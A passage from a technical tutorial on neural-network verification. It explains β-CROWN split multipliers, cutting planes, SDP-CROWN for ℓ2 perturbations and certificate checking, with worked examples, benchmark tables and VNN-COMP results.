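β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, gives every split neuron a multiplier of this kind. Suppose back-substitution reaches a neuron whose value h has coefficient c:

| Split condition | Replacement for c·h |
|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | (c − β)·z |
| z ≤ 0 | β·z |

Each replacement is at most c·h wherever its condition holds. In the first row, h = z and the extra term −βz is at most zero. In the second row, h = 0 and βz is at most zero. Neurons that the verifier has not split keep their usual lines. The new coefficients then pass back through the earlier layers as usual, so adding β to an existing CROWN program requires only a small change.

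Collect the multipliers into a vector β. At the input, the bound has the form

margin(x) ≥ (a + Pβ)·x + r·β + k

for every x in the perturbation set that meets the conditions. Without splits, a and k are the vector and constant from ordinary back-substitution. The matrix P and the vector r hold the split neurons' pre-activations, written as linear functions of the input, with a minus sign for neurons that are on. Minimising over a ball of radius ε around x0 gives the closed form

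g(β) = (a + Pβ)·x0 + r·β + k − ε‖a + Pβ‖_q,

where ‖·‖_q is again the dual norm. For h2 + 0.3, a is (1, -1), P is (-1, 1), r is 0 and k is 0.3, which gives 0.3 − 2·|1 − β| as before.

For fixed slopes, g is concave in β because its first three terms are linear in β and the last subtracts a norm, which is convex. In a deep network, changing a multiplier in a later layer can also flip the sign of an earlier neuron's coefficient, which replaces the neuron's lower line with its chord. The function stays concave as long as the earlier relaxation keeps z between l and u, where the chord is never below the lower line.

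Gradient ascent optimises β in the same way as the slopes, except that clipping only keeps β from going below zero. For a neuron split to be on, the derivative of g with respect to β is −z at the current worst input, so β grows while that input violates the condition. In the example, z starts at −2, so two steps of size 0.25 take β from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.

Wang and colleagues optimise α and β together for 20 iterations with Adam, using step sizes of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so this search can also stop early. The best α and β again reach the LP bound, which now includes the split conditions.

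### Starting from the parent's slopes

A subproblem differs from its parent by one condition, so the parent's slopes are a natural starting point, and a few iterations may be enough. But copying the slopes and setting the new β to zero can lower the bound, as happened with h2 + 0.3.

The formulas above give a better starting value for β. Suppose the parent used the line αz for a neuron with a positive coefficient c. In the half where the neuron is on, setting β = (1 − α)c leaves (c − β)z = αc·z, the same term as in the parent. In the half where it is off, β = αc gives the same term. If the other slopes and multipliers stay the same, both halves start at the parent's bound. For h2 + 0.3, the parent had α = 0 and c = 1, so in the half where the neuron is on, β starts at 1 and the bound starts at 0.3.

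If c is negative, β can start at zero. The parent used the chord, and replacing it with the neuron's exact value in each half cannot lower the bound, provided z stays between l and u.

The intermediate bounds can come from the parent too, apart from those of the split neurons.

### Impossible cases and completeness

Some combinations of conditions contradict each other. Suppose the example network had a fourth neuron, h4 = ReLU(x1 − 0.5), and the output were h1 + h2 − h4 + 0.2, which has a true minimum of 0.2. In the case where h1 and h2 are off and h4 is on, the first two conditions add up to 2·x1 ≤ 0, but the third requires x1 ≥ 0.5, so no input belongs to this case.

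Plain back-substitution does not detect the contradiction. It sets h1 and h2 to 0 and h4 to x1 − 0.5, which gives 0.7 − x1, whose minimum over the square is −0.3. No unstable neurons are left to split, so the subproblem stays unresolved and the verifier never proves the property, even though it holds. *Fast and Complete* uses this kind of failure to prove that branch and bound with plain back-substitution is incomplete.

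With multipliers, the contradiction shows up as a bound that rises without limit. Give the conditions on h1 and h2 the multiplier t and the condition on h4 the multiplier 2t. The added terms are

t·(x1 + x2) + t·(x1 − x2) − 2t·(x1 − 0.5) = t,

so the bound becomes -0.3 + t. It is positive once t exceeds 0.3, and the verifier discards the case as it would any proved one. The conclusion is correct, because a case without inputs contains no counterexample. In duality theory, this is the general rule for linear programmes: if the constraints contradict each other and the dual has a feasible point, the dual is unbounded.

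*Fast and Complete* had to call a linear-programming solver to detect such cases. To limit these calls, it waited until 12,000 unresolved subproblems had accumulated. When the solver proved a subproblem or found it impossible, the verifier also tested the parent, since settling the parent removes all its descendants.

β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks without a solver. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each subproblem is a linear function with linear conditions and contains no slopes. Its dual is concave, so a search that converges finds the exact minimum, or an unlimited rise if the case is impossible. Wang and colleagues note that a fixed step size may not converge, so the guarantee needs a line search, which chooses the length of each step by testing the bound. In practice, the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time long before it has split every neuron.

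### Activations other than ReLU

A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but a sigmoid or a sine stays curved after any number of splits. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, splits such a neuron at a point s into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s. Each case covers a narrower interval, which allows tighter linear bounds. GenBaB computes good split points in advance and looks them up during the search, because zero is not always the best place to split.

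The function z² on [-1, 1] shows the effect. Its chord is the constant 1, which is 1 too high at z = 0. After a split at zero, the chords are −z and z, and the largest error is 0.25. Each further halving of the intervals divides the largest error by four, so splitting can bring the bound as close as necessary to a positive minimum in this example, but the relaxation never becomes exact. Wang and colleagues point out that completeness is hard to guarantee for activations without linear pieces.

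### What splitting added in 2021

In 2021, β-CROWN raised verified accuracy on networks for which a single bounding pass had been too loose. On ConvSmall, a convolutional network for handwritten digits, CROWN and DeepPoly certified 15.8% of 1,000 images. β-CROWN with FSB certified 72.7%, in an average of 7 seconds per image. PGD attacks showed that the network was robust on at most 73.2% of the images, so about five remained undecided.

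This comparison combines the gains from splitting with those from optimised slopes. The earlier results for joint optimisation without splits, on three other classifiers, help to separate the two:

| Network | CROWN/DeepPoly | Joint optimisation, no splits | β-CROWN with splits | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (CNN-A-Adv) | 1.0% | 14.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| Photographs (CNN-A-Mix) | 23.5% | 25.0% | 41.5% | 53.0% |
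| Photographs (CNN-B-Adv) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |

Most of the gain on these networks came from splitting. Splitting took longer, averaging 21 to 50 seconds per image, and still left 6 to 18.5% of the images undecided. On a digit network with eight layers of 100 neurons, 20% of the images stayed undecided, even though a mixed-integer solver had first tightened some of the bounds on its hidden neurons.

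A second experiment compared complete verifiers on 100 properties for each of three photograph classifiers, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out:

| Verifier and splitting rule | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| *Fast and Complete*, BaBSR | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
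| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The methods in the first three rows use the same splitting rule, so most of the difference comes from the bounding method and the hardware. On the base network, the linear-programming verifier examined about 1,000 subproblems per property, at 2.3 seconds each, while β-CROWN examined about 510,000, at less than half a millisecond each. For a single subproblem with fixed limits, β-CROWN's bound cannot exceed the linear programme's, so its advantage came from bounding far more subproblems in the same time.

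The multipliers in β-CROWN can improve on *Fast and Complete*. On the deep network, the average number of subproblems fell from 2,455 to 205. On the base network, it rose from about 120,000 to 510,000, but the average time fell by two thirds. Faster code accounts for part of that speedup. The exact time ratios also depend on the machines, because Wang and colleagues took the other verifiers' times from published reports.

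Changing the splitting rule from BaBSR to FSB nearly halved the time on the base network but hardly changed it on the deep network, where BaBSR already needed few splits.

### The verification competition

The main public comparison of current verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, and they give no bonus for speed. The 2025 placings come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 placings from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

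| Place | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck |
| 3 | PyRAT | PyRAT |
| 4 | CORA | NeuralSAT |
| 5 | NNV | NNV |

α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes, β multipliers and GenBaB with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation. Zhou and colleagues list it as the overall winner of every competition from 2021 to 2025, so the 2026 result is its sixth win in a row. Its developers also proposed at least six of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, but a team is likely to propose problems that its own tool can handle.

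The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It also optimises ReLU slopes in the style of α-CROWN and splits neurons on a graphics processor. PyRAT and CORA placed highly by propagating zonotopes, the symmetric shapes that DeepZ used, instead of optimising slopes.

Another newcomer, SuperSimple, comes close to testing the value of splitting. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. Konstantin Kaulen entered it as a baseline to see how many properties can be settled without anything more elaborate. It came ninth, ahead of four tools that can be more sophisticated, but three of those had entered only 11 to 14 of the regular benchmarks, and the fourth had a bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

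The ranking probably understates how often a simple method is enough in ordinary use. For several image benchmarks, including the 100-class and 200-class photograph sets and the vision transformers, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN or a similar method could already certify. The remaining images are hard cases, which suit a contest between advanced verifiers but do not represent the images a classifier normally receives.

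### Looking two splits ahead

FSB tries each candidate split once and measures the immediate effect. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tries a second split inside each half before choosing the first. Splitting a neuron may have little immediate effect but make the next split much more useful. In Score B, for instance, splitting h1 leaves the overall bound at -0.5, but splitting h2 afterwards proves the property.

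The lookahead score also rewards balance. If one half makes progress p and the other makes progress s, the combined score is

p·s / (p + s + 1).

A split that makes progress of 5 in each half scores about 2.3, while one that makes progress of 9 in one half and 1 in the other scores about 0.8. Balance matters because the verifier has to settle both halves, and a split that leaves one of them as hard as before saves little work.

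Trying pairs of splits takes time, so Davis and colleagues use lookahead only near the top of the search, where a bad choice affects every later subproblem. In α,β-CROWN, they applied it to 15 candidates per decision for the first five rounds and then returned to FSB. The number of properties solved rose from 617 to 619 out of 1,072 across six image classifiers. On the properties that needed branch and bound, the average time fell by 8 to 22%, depending on the network.

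The gains were larger but less even in Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. On one benchmark of 235 properties, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47, an increase of 57%. This result depends heavily on the settings. Changing the depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6, for example, reduced the count to 36. On the other benchmarks, the change ranged from three fewer properties solved to twelve more. Lookahead increased the time to solve an easy property from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds and cut the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

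The trial splits can also produce useful limits. If a neuron's lower limit is 0.1 in one half and 0.2 in the other, then 0.1 is a valid lower limit for the whole subproblem, and the neuron is always on. Marabou kept such limits, which shortened the average time on one benchmark from 148 to 115 seconds. Davis and colleagues left them out of α,β-CROWN, arguing that its bounds can loosen when intermediate limits tighten and that reusing the limits would be unsound. CROWN's adaptive rule can loosen bounds in this way, but the limits are still valid because they hold in both halves. If a new limit is looser than the old one, the verifier can keep the old one.

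## Optimising over tighter relaxations

Splitting proved Score B, 2.5 − h1 − h2, with three cases. Two inequalities prove it without any:

h1 ≤ 1 + x2, and h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

If h1 is off, it equals 0, which is at most 1 + x2 because 1 + x2 is never negative on the square. If h1 is on, it equals x1 + x2, which is at most 1 + x2 because x1 is at most 1. So h1 ≤ 1 + x2 in both cases, and the same argument with the sign of x2 reversed gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so Score B is at least 0.5, which is its true minimum.

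No choice of slopes could give this bound, because slopes only produce upper lines that are functions of the pre-activation, and the chord is the best of those. Salman and colleagues proved their limit under the assumption that each pre-activation varies freely over its own interval. The inequality h1 ≤ 1 + x2 avoids that limit by using one of the neuron's inputs separately.

### One neuron and all its inputs

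The same argument with x1 and x2 exchanged gives h1 ≤ 1 + x1. The average of the two upper bounds on h1 is 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1, which is the chord. So the triangle uses one fixed mixture of two stronger inequalities, and a verifier can optimise the mixture instead. With weights s and t between 0 and 1,

h1 ≤ 1 + s·x1 + (1 − s)·x2, and h2 ≤ 1 + t·x1 − (1 − t)·x2.

The certified bound on Score B is then 0.5 − 2·max(s, t). The chords correspond to s = t = 0.5, which gives a bound of −0.5. Two gradient steps of size 0.25 raise the bound, first to 0 and then to 0.5.

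Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe all the inequalities of this kind. Let z = w·x + b, with each input x_i between L_i and U_i, and suppose for simplicity that the weights are positive. (For a negative weight, L_i and U_i change places.) Choose a set I of inputs and one further input k. Let r be the value of z when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and all the others at their upper limits. If r ≥ 0, but moving x_k to its lower limit as well would make z negative, then

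h ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − L_i) + r·(x_k − L_k)/(U_k − L_k),

where the sum runs over I. With h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, these inequalities give the smallest convex region for the neuron and its inputs together. A neuron with 20 inputs can need about 1.8 million of them.

A verifier can find the most restrictive inequality at a given point without listing them all. It sorts the inputs by their relative distance from the lower limit and adds them to I in that order while r stays non-negative. For Score B, the relaxed point that gave the bound of -0.5 was x = (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5. There x2 is halfway along its range and x1 is at the top, so x2 enters I first. This gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2, which the point violates by 0.5. The same procedure for h2 gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

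Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. FastC2V runs back-substitution with DeepPoly's lines, finds the worst relaxed point, replaces the chords that a violated inequality can improve on, and runs again. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to a linear programme in three rounds. The table gives the number of images certified out of the first 1,000 in each test set, with the average time per image:

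| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle programme | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6×100 | 160, 0.7 s | 279, 8.7 s | 201, 51 s | 429, 137 s | 842 |
| Digits, 9×200 | 259, 5.6 s | 392, 57 s | 307, 2,825 s | 528, 3,451 s | 911 |
| Digits, ConvBig | 652, 7.4 s | 691, 16 s | 743, 25 s | 771, 102 s | 831 |
| Photographs, ConvSmall | 359, 2.8 s | 390, 15 s | 373, 38 s | 398, 105 s | 482 |

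FastC2V uses one well-chosen inequality per neuron. It certified more images than the triangle programme, which solves a weaker relaxation exactly, on six of the seven networks tested. The programme also bounded every hidden neuron, as LP-ALL does, so α-CROWN cannot give tighter bounds.

### Exponentially many multipliers

FastC2V picks inequalities by how much a point violates them, which is only a heuristic for which ones will raise the bound. Optimising the bound directly requires a Lagrange multiplier for each of exponentially many inequalities. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl et al., 2021) offers two ways to handle this.

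Active Set starts with the triangle's multipliers and improves them by supergradient ascent. After a fixed number of steps, it finds the inequalities that the current minimising values violate most and adds their multipliers to those it optimises, which increases memory use. The new multipliers offer the steepest immediate gain because the derivative of the dual function with respect to a multiplier equals the violation of its inequality.

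Saddle Point avoids the list by using a Frank–Wolfe method. Each step moves the multipliers towards a corner of their allowed region, where each neuron has at most one non-zero multiplier from the large family. The dual function depends on the multipliers only through a few sums, so the algorithm stores the sums and discards the individual values. The method requires a cap on each neuron's total, and a cap that is too low loosens the bound. Like the earlier dual methods, both algorithms can stop at any time.

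The inequalities assume only that each input stays within its own range. If the verifier has found narrower limits on z by other means, the new region can be looser than the triangle built from those limits. De Palma and colleagues therefore add these limits to the relaxation and rederive the inequalities.

Branch and bound needs far fewer subproblems with the tighter relaxation. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists published results on the three photograph classifiers used to test β-CROWN. On the base network, with the same splitting rule, Lagrangian decomposition on the triangle relaxation needed about 195,000 subproblems and 808 seconds per property, while Active Set needed 12,000 subproblems and 382 seconds, although each subproblem took longer.

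### Constraints on several neurons

The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is also a valid joint constraint on the two neurons. Some verifiers, such as kPoly, find such constraints directly by relaxing small groups of neurons in the same layer together. OptC2V certified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks above. The two kinds of constraint could also be combined.

GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, accepts constraints between any neurons in any layers. It starts from the mixed-integer form of the problem, in which each unstable neuron has a switch q that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

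h ≤ u·q, and h ≤ z − l·(1 − q).

Letting q take any value from 0 to 1 recovers the triangle relaxation. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every actual run of the network satisfies but some relaxed points violate. It can involve pre-activations, outputs and switches.

Each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0, as a split condition does in β-CROWN, and the multiplier changes the coefficients during back-substitution. For Score B and the cut h1 + h2 ≤ 2,

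2.5 − h1 − h2 ≥ 2.5 − 2β − (1 − β)·(h1 + h2).

For β up to 1, the coefficients of h1 and h2 are negative or zero, so the chords replace the neurons and the bound becomes 0.5 − (1 − β)·x1. Its minimum is −0.5 + β, which reaches 0.5 at β = 1. In a larger network, gradient ascent adjusts β and the slopes together.

The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver, with its own branching turned off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier collects new cuts as they appear. It bounds the easiest subproblems first, leaving the harder ones for later, when the cuts are stronger.

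On the three photograph classifiers, the cuts reduced β-CROWN's average time from 118 to 4.1 seconds, from 78 to 3.0 seconds, and from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds. Most of the gain came from eliminating every timeout, since three one-hour timeouts contributed 108 of the 118 seconds on the base network. The average number of subproblems fell from 208,000 to 2,600 on the base network, but rose from 41 to 111 on the deep network, where splitting already worked well.

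### Cuts from cases already proved

A mixed-integer solver is too slow to supply cuts for the largest networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take them from the search itself, in a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them on, so

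q1 + q3 ≥ 1.

This cut removes real inputs, but only inputs that the verifier has already proved safe.

The cut has no effect in the same search tree at first, because every other subproblem took the opposite branch somewhere on the path to the proved case and so already satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to prove the case again with fewer conditions. In the proof of Score B, one case had h1 on and h2 off. Dropping the condition on h1 leaves the bound at 0.5, so having h2 off is enough, and the cut becomes q2 = 1 for all the remaining inputs. BICCOS records how much each split raised the bound to decide which conditions to drop, and keeps the splits with positive multipliers. It also grows several shallow trees before the main search, since a cut from one tree can help in another.

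On two benchmarks whose networks have 14 to 32 million parameters, BICCOS verified 125 and 140 properties, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN. Cuts from the mixed-integer solver did not help on these benchmarks, with 119 and 134 properties verified. On CNN-A-Adv, an adversarially trained image classifier, BICCOS certified 49% of images against ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, and attacks showed that at most 50% were robust.

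### Zonotopes in place of boxes

The earlier dual methods give each pre-activation a separate interval. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the resulting box with a zonotope, the set of points c + E·y with every coordinate of y between -1 and 1. The columns of E encode how the neurons vary together.

For Score B, the zonotope is the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The separate intervals omit this constraint, and including it lets the dual reach the true minimum of 0.5.

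With many neurons, minimising over a zonotope is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. Jordan and colleagues therefore divide the neurons into groups and solve each group separately. If each group has one neuron, the relaxation is the same as the box. For a pair of neurons, the zonotope is a polygon, and the minimum lies at a corner, at a point where an edge crosses an axis, or at the origin. An algorithm can list all these points in O(m log m) time, where m is the number of columns in E. Their method, ZonoDual, improves the multipliers using a fast version of the dual, then evaluates a tighter, slower version once at the end.

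### Why ℓ2 balls are harder for α-CROWN

For an ℓ2 ball, back-substitution still minimises the final linear function exactly. The bound loosens earlier, because the lines around the neurons must hold for every combination of pre-activations between l and u. These combinations form a box, and a box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

The margin 11 − ReLU(x1) − … − ReLU(x100), with the 100 inputs in the unit ball around the origin, has a true minimum of 1, because the ReLUs add up to at most 10. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so its ReLU is bounded above by the chord 0.5·x_i + 0.5. The chords' constants add up to 50 and their linear terms to at most 5, so the certified lower bound is 11 − 55 = −44.

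Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, remove this loss with one extra multiplier per layer. Let c be the coefficients of the neurons, g the slopes of the linear bound, and suppose the pre-activations lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. For any λ > 0,

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½·( λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ ),

where φ_i is the smallest of c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i and 0.

They derive this from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that represents every pair of neurons and usually takes time proportional to n³. Weak duality gives the same formula. Inside the ball, ‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ² is at most zero, so adding λ/2 times this quantity to c·ReLU(z) − g·z cannot increase the value. The resulting expression separates into one function per neuron, and each function has a closed-form minimum.

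In the example, the slopes stay at -0.5 and the best λ is 5. The subtracted constant falls from 50 to 5, and the bound rises from -44 to 1, which is exact. Chiu and colleagues prove that the best λ gives the tightest possible constant for a single layer when the ball's centre is at zero, and that the constant improves by a factor of at most √n.

They tested the method on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. On the largest, a photograph classifier with 65,000 neurons, they used ℓ2 perturbations of 8/255:

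| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5% | 289 s |
| BICCOS | 6% | 282 s |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Upper limit from PGD | 72.5% | |

Multiplying together one number from each layer certified about eight times as many images as the best branch-and-bound method. The training favours this calculation, but that does not explain why the other methods did so badly. SDP-CROWN was not always ahead. On a small digit network, it certified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds, while β-CROWN certified 36% in 302 seconds and a full semidefinite programme certified 53% in about 18 minutes.

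### Geometric loss and functional loss

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks without such training. It distinguishes two sources of looseness. Geometric loss comes from replacing the true set of pre-activations with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss comes from using a linear bound that is not the best for that set.

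α-CROWN has only geometric loss in this sense, because its lines are the best possible for a box. SDP-CROWN has less geometric loss, but it can still be large when a layer stretches the ball unevenly. Let z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1·x2 over the unit disc. The pairs (z1, z2) fill a thin, tilted ellipse, about 1.41 from centre to tip and 0.14 from centre to side. SDP-CROWN allows only ellipses aligned with the axes, so it has to use a circle of radius 1.41. The circle is ten times too wide in the thin direction and reaches almost to the corners of the box.

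Functional loss arises because SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's slopes and improves only the constant. For example, if the margin is 1.2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) and (z1, z2) lies in a disc of radius 2 around (-1, -1), each pre-activation ranges from -3 to 1, so the chords have slope 0.25.

| Method | Linear lower bound | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chords over the box | −0.25·(z1 + z2) − 0.3 | -0.51 |
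| Same slopes, best λ | −0.25·(z1 + z2) − 0.05 | -0.26 |
| Free slopes, best λ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The true minimum is 0.2. The last two rows use the same disc as the set, so the difference between them is entirely functional loss.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN addresses both losses. It lets gradient ascent choose the slopes g freely, and it keeps the tilted ellipse itself, described as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weights W. Each neuron now has its own multiplier λ_j, and the bound needs a number σ such that

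Σ λ_j(z_j − ẑ_j)² ≤ σ everywhere in the image.

The smallest such σ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from W, the multipliers and the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Optimising this eigenvalue exactly would require solving a large semidefinite programme. The method instead uses an upper bound on it, the largest row sum of absolute values, and tightens this bound by also optimising a scaling of the rows and columns. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if they share a window, so most entries of the matrix are zero and a GPU can compute the row sums quickly.

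### Results on ordinary and regularised networks

The table gives verified accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations and the average time per image, with a limit of 150 seconds for the methods that split. Only the last two networks had Lipschitz regularisation.

| Network and radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | With branch and bound | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
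| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5%, 3 s | 12.5%, 122 s | 9%, 8 s | 39.5%, 25 s | 49%, 49 s | 63.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5%, 3 s | 12.5%, 118 s | 14.5%, 7 s | 37.5%, 21 s | 42%, 43 s | 53% |
| Photographs, normal training, 8/255 | 5%, 2 s | 24%, 105 s | 34.5%, 7 s | 51.5%, 21 s | 61.5%, 40 s | 75.5% |
| Digits, normal training, 0.15 | 3%, 2 s | 29.5%, 109 s | 42%, 8 s | 69%, 10 s | 86.5%, 27 s | 98% |
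| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0%, 2 s | 2.5%, 147 s | 33%, 8 s | 90.5%, 4 s | 96.5%, 7 s | 98.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-C, 24/255 | 24.5%, 2 s | 35.5%, 38 s | 42.5%, 5 s | 45%, 3 s | 45.5%, 7 s | 47% |
| Photographs, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5%, 11 s | 6%, 139 s | 63.5%, 39 s | 66.5%, 8 s | 70.5%, 14 s | 72.5% |

On CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS came within a percentage point of the upper limit for ℓ∞ perturbations. For ℓ2 perturbations of 32/255, it certified 13.5%, 50 points below the limit. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the shape and size of the perturbation set.

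The gain on CNN-C is only 2.5 points because SDP-CROWN was already within 4.5 points of the upper limit. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1.06 for CNN-C and 632 for CNN-A-Adv. On regularised networks, a ball propagated from layer to layer using these constants already fits closely, so the experiments used it without the affine image, and the gain comes from the free slopes. On the other networks, the experiments applied the affine image to the first layer.

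Regularisation makes certification easier but can reduce ordinary accuracy. A regularised classifier with the same architecture as CNN-A-Adv classified 62% of photographs correctly, compared with 70.5% for CNN-A-Adv. The new method therefore matters most for networks trained without certification in mind. It currently works only for ReLU networks.

To combine the method with branch and bound, Chiu and colleagues optimise the multipliers λ_j and the scaling before any split, then keep them fixed. For each subproblem, they adjust only the parameters that take less compute to optimise, starting from the parent's values.

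### Choosing between splits and a tighter relaxation

The choice of bound depends partly on how long it takes to compute for each subproblem. In a balanced search, each level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems. A bound that takes eight times as long to compute therefore saves time only if it settles subproblems more than three levels earlier. De Palma and colleagues switch between bounds during the search, using the fast one for easy subproblems and the tight one for hard ones.

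It also depends on how many neurons cause the looseness. In Score C, a single split of y was enough, but the margin with 100 neurons in a ball needs many more. If more than 17 neurons remain unsplit, the triangles allow those neurons alone to add up to more than 11, so the bound stays negative. Every case therefore needs at least 83 splits, which makes about 10^25 cases, while SDP-CROWN proves the property with one multiplier and no splits.

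For ℓ∞ perturbations, it makes sense to start with optimised slopes and splits, and to add cuts if the number of subproblems keeps growing. For ℓ2 perturbations, tightening the relaxation should come before splitting. On CNN-A-Adv, adding splits to the affine-image bound raised verified accuracy from 39.5% to 49% and doubled the average time. β-CROWN, which uses splits with the looser relaxation, took two and a half times as long as this combination and certified about a quarter as many images.

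## Checking that a reported certificate is valid

Suppose a verifier reports a certified lower bound of 0.3 on Score A. Before relying on it, the recipient should check whether the method is mathematically sound, whether the program computed the bound correctly, and whether the property it proved is the one that matters. The mathematics is usually the easiest to check, since any slopes from 0 to 1 give a valid bound. Most known failures come from bugs, rounding, and differences between the verified network and the one in use.

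### Recomputing the bound from the final slopes

A checker can ignore how the search found the slopes. It needs the network, the perturbation set and the final slopes, and it computes the bound once. For Score A with α1 = α2 = 0.25, the check has four steps:

1. Recompute the limits on the hidden neurons. The pre-activation x1 + 1 lies in [0, 2], so h3 is always on.
2. Confirm that both slopes are between 0 and 1.
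3. Substitute the lines: 0.25·(x1 + x2) + 0.25·(x1 − x2) − 0.5·(x1 + 1) + 0.8 = 0.3.
4. Minimise over the square. No x1 or x2 is left, so the bound is 0.3.

Written with multipliers, the whole proof is one identity:

y − 0.3 = 0.75·h1 + 0.25·(h1 − x1 − x2) + 0.75·h2 + 0.25·(h2 − x1 + x2).

All four terms are non-negative, because a ReLU's output is never below zero or below its input.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives the general form. Write the inequalities of the relaxation as Av ≤ b. A vector of multipliers λ proves that c·v ≤ τ if

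λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = cᵀ, and λᵀb ≤ τ.

A similar vector λ, with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0, proves that no input satisfies the conditions of a case. For the impossible case in the section on splitting, multiplying the three conditions by 1, 1 and 2 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time for such a check grows linearly with the number of non-zero entries in A and the length of the fractions.

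Rounding causes fewer problems when a certificate stores slopes instead of a full set of multipliers. The equation λᵀA = cᵀ must hold exactly, and a solver's rounded multipliers may violate it slightly. A checker that starts from slopes computes the other multipliers itself, so the equation holds in exact arithmetic. If the file contained a slope of 0.2499 instead of 0.25, the bound on Score A would fall to 0.2998 but still be valid. Rounding the β multipliers for split neurons also leaves the bound valid, as long as they remain non-negative.

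The limits on hidden neurons need proofs too. If a file for Score B gave the limits on h1 and h2 as [-2, 0.5] instead of [-2, 2], each chord would become 0.2·(z + 2), and the check would return 1.3, although the true minimum is 0.5. The checker must therefore recompute the limits, starting from the first layer, or use stored slopes that prove each one. In Score C, for example, the limit y ≥ 0.3 needs its own pair of slopes.

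After branch and bound, the checker also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole perturbation set. If the proof for Score B omitted the case where both neurons are on, a quarter of the square would be unproved. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits. β-CROWN averaged 510,000 subproblems on one photograph classifier, which would leave roughly 255,000 final cases to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing unnecessary steps makes proofs 37 to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30 to 88%.

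One input that violates a property is enough to refute it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if every true property had an equally short proof, NP would equal coNP, and whether it does is a major open problem. The paper also notes that a verifier's proof can be flawed even when the property holds, so a failed check does not refute the property.

### Rounding in the verifier

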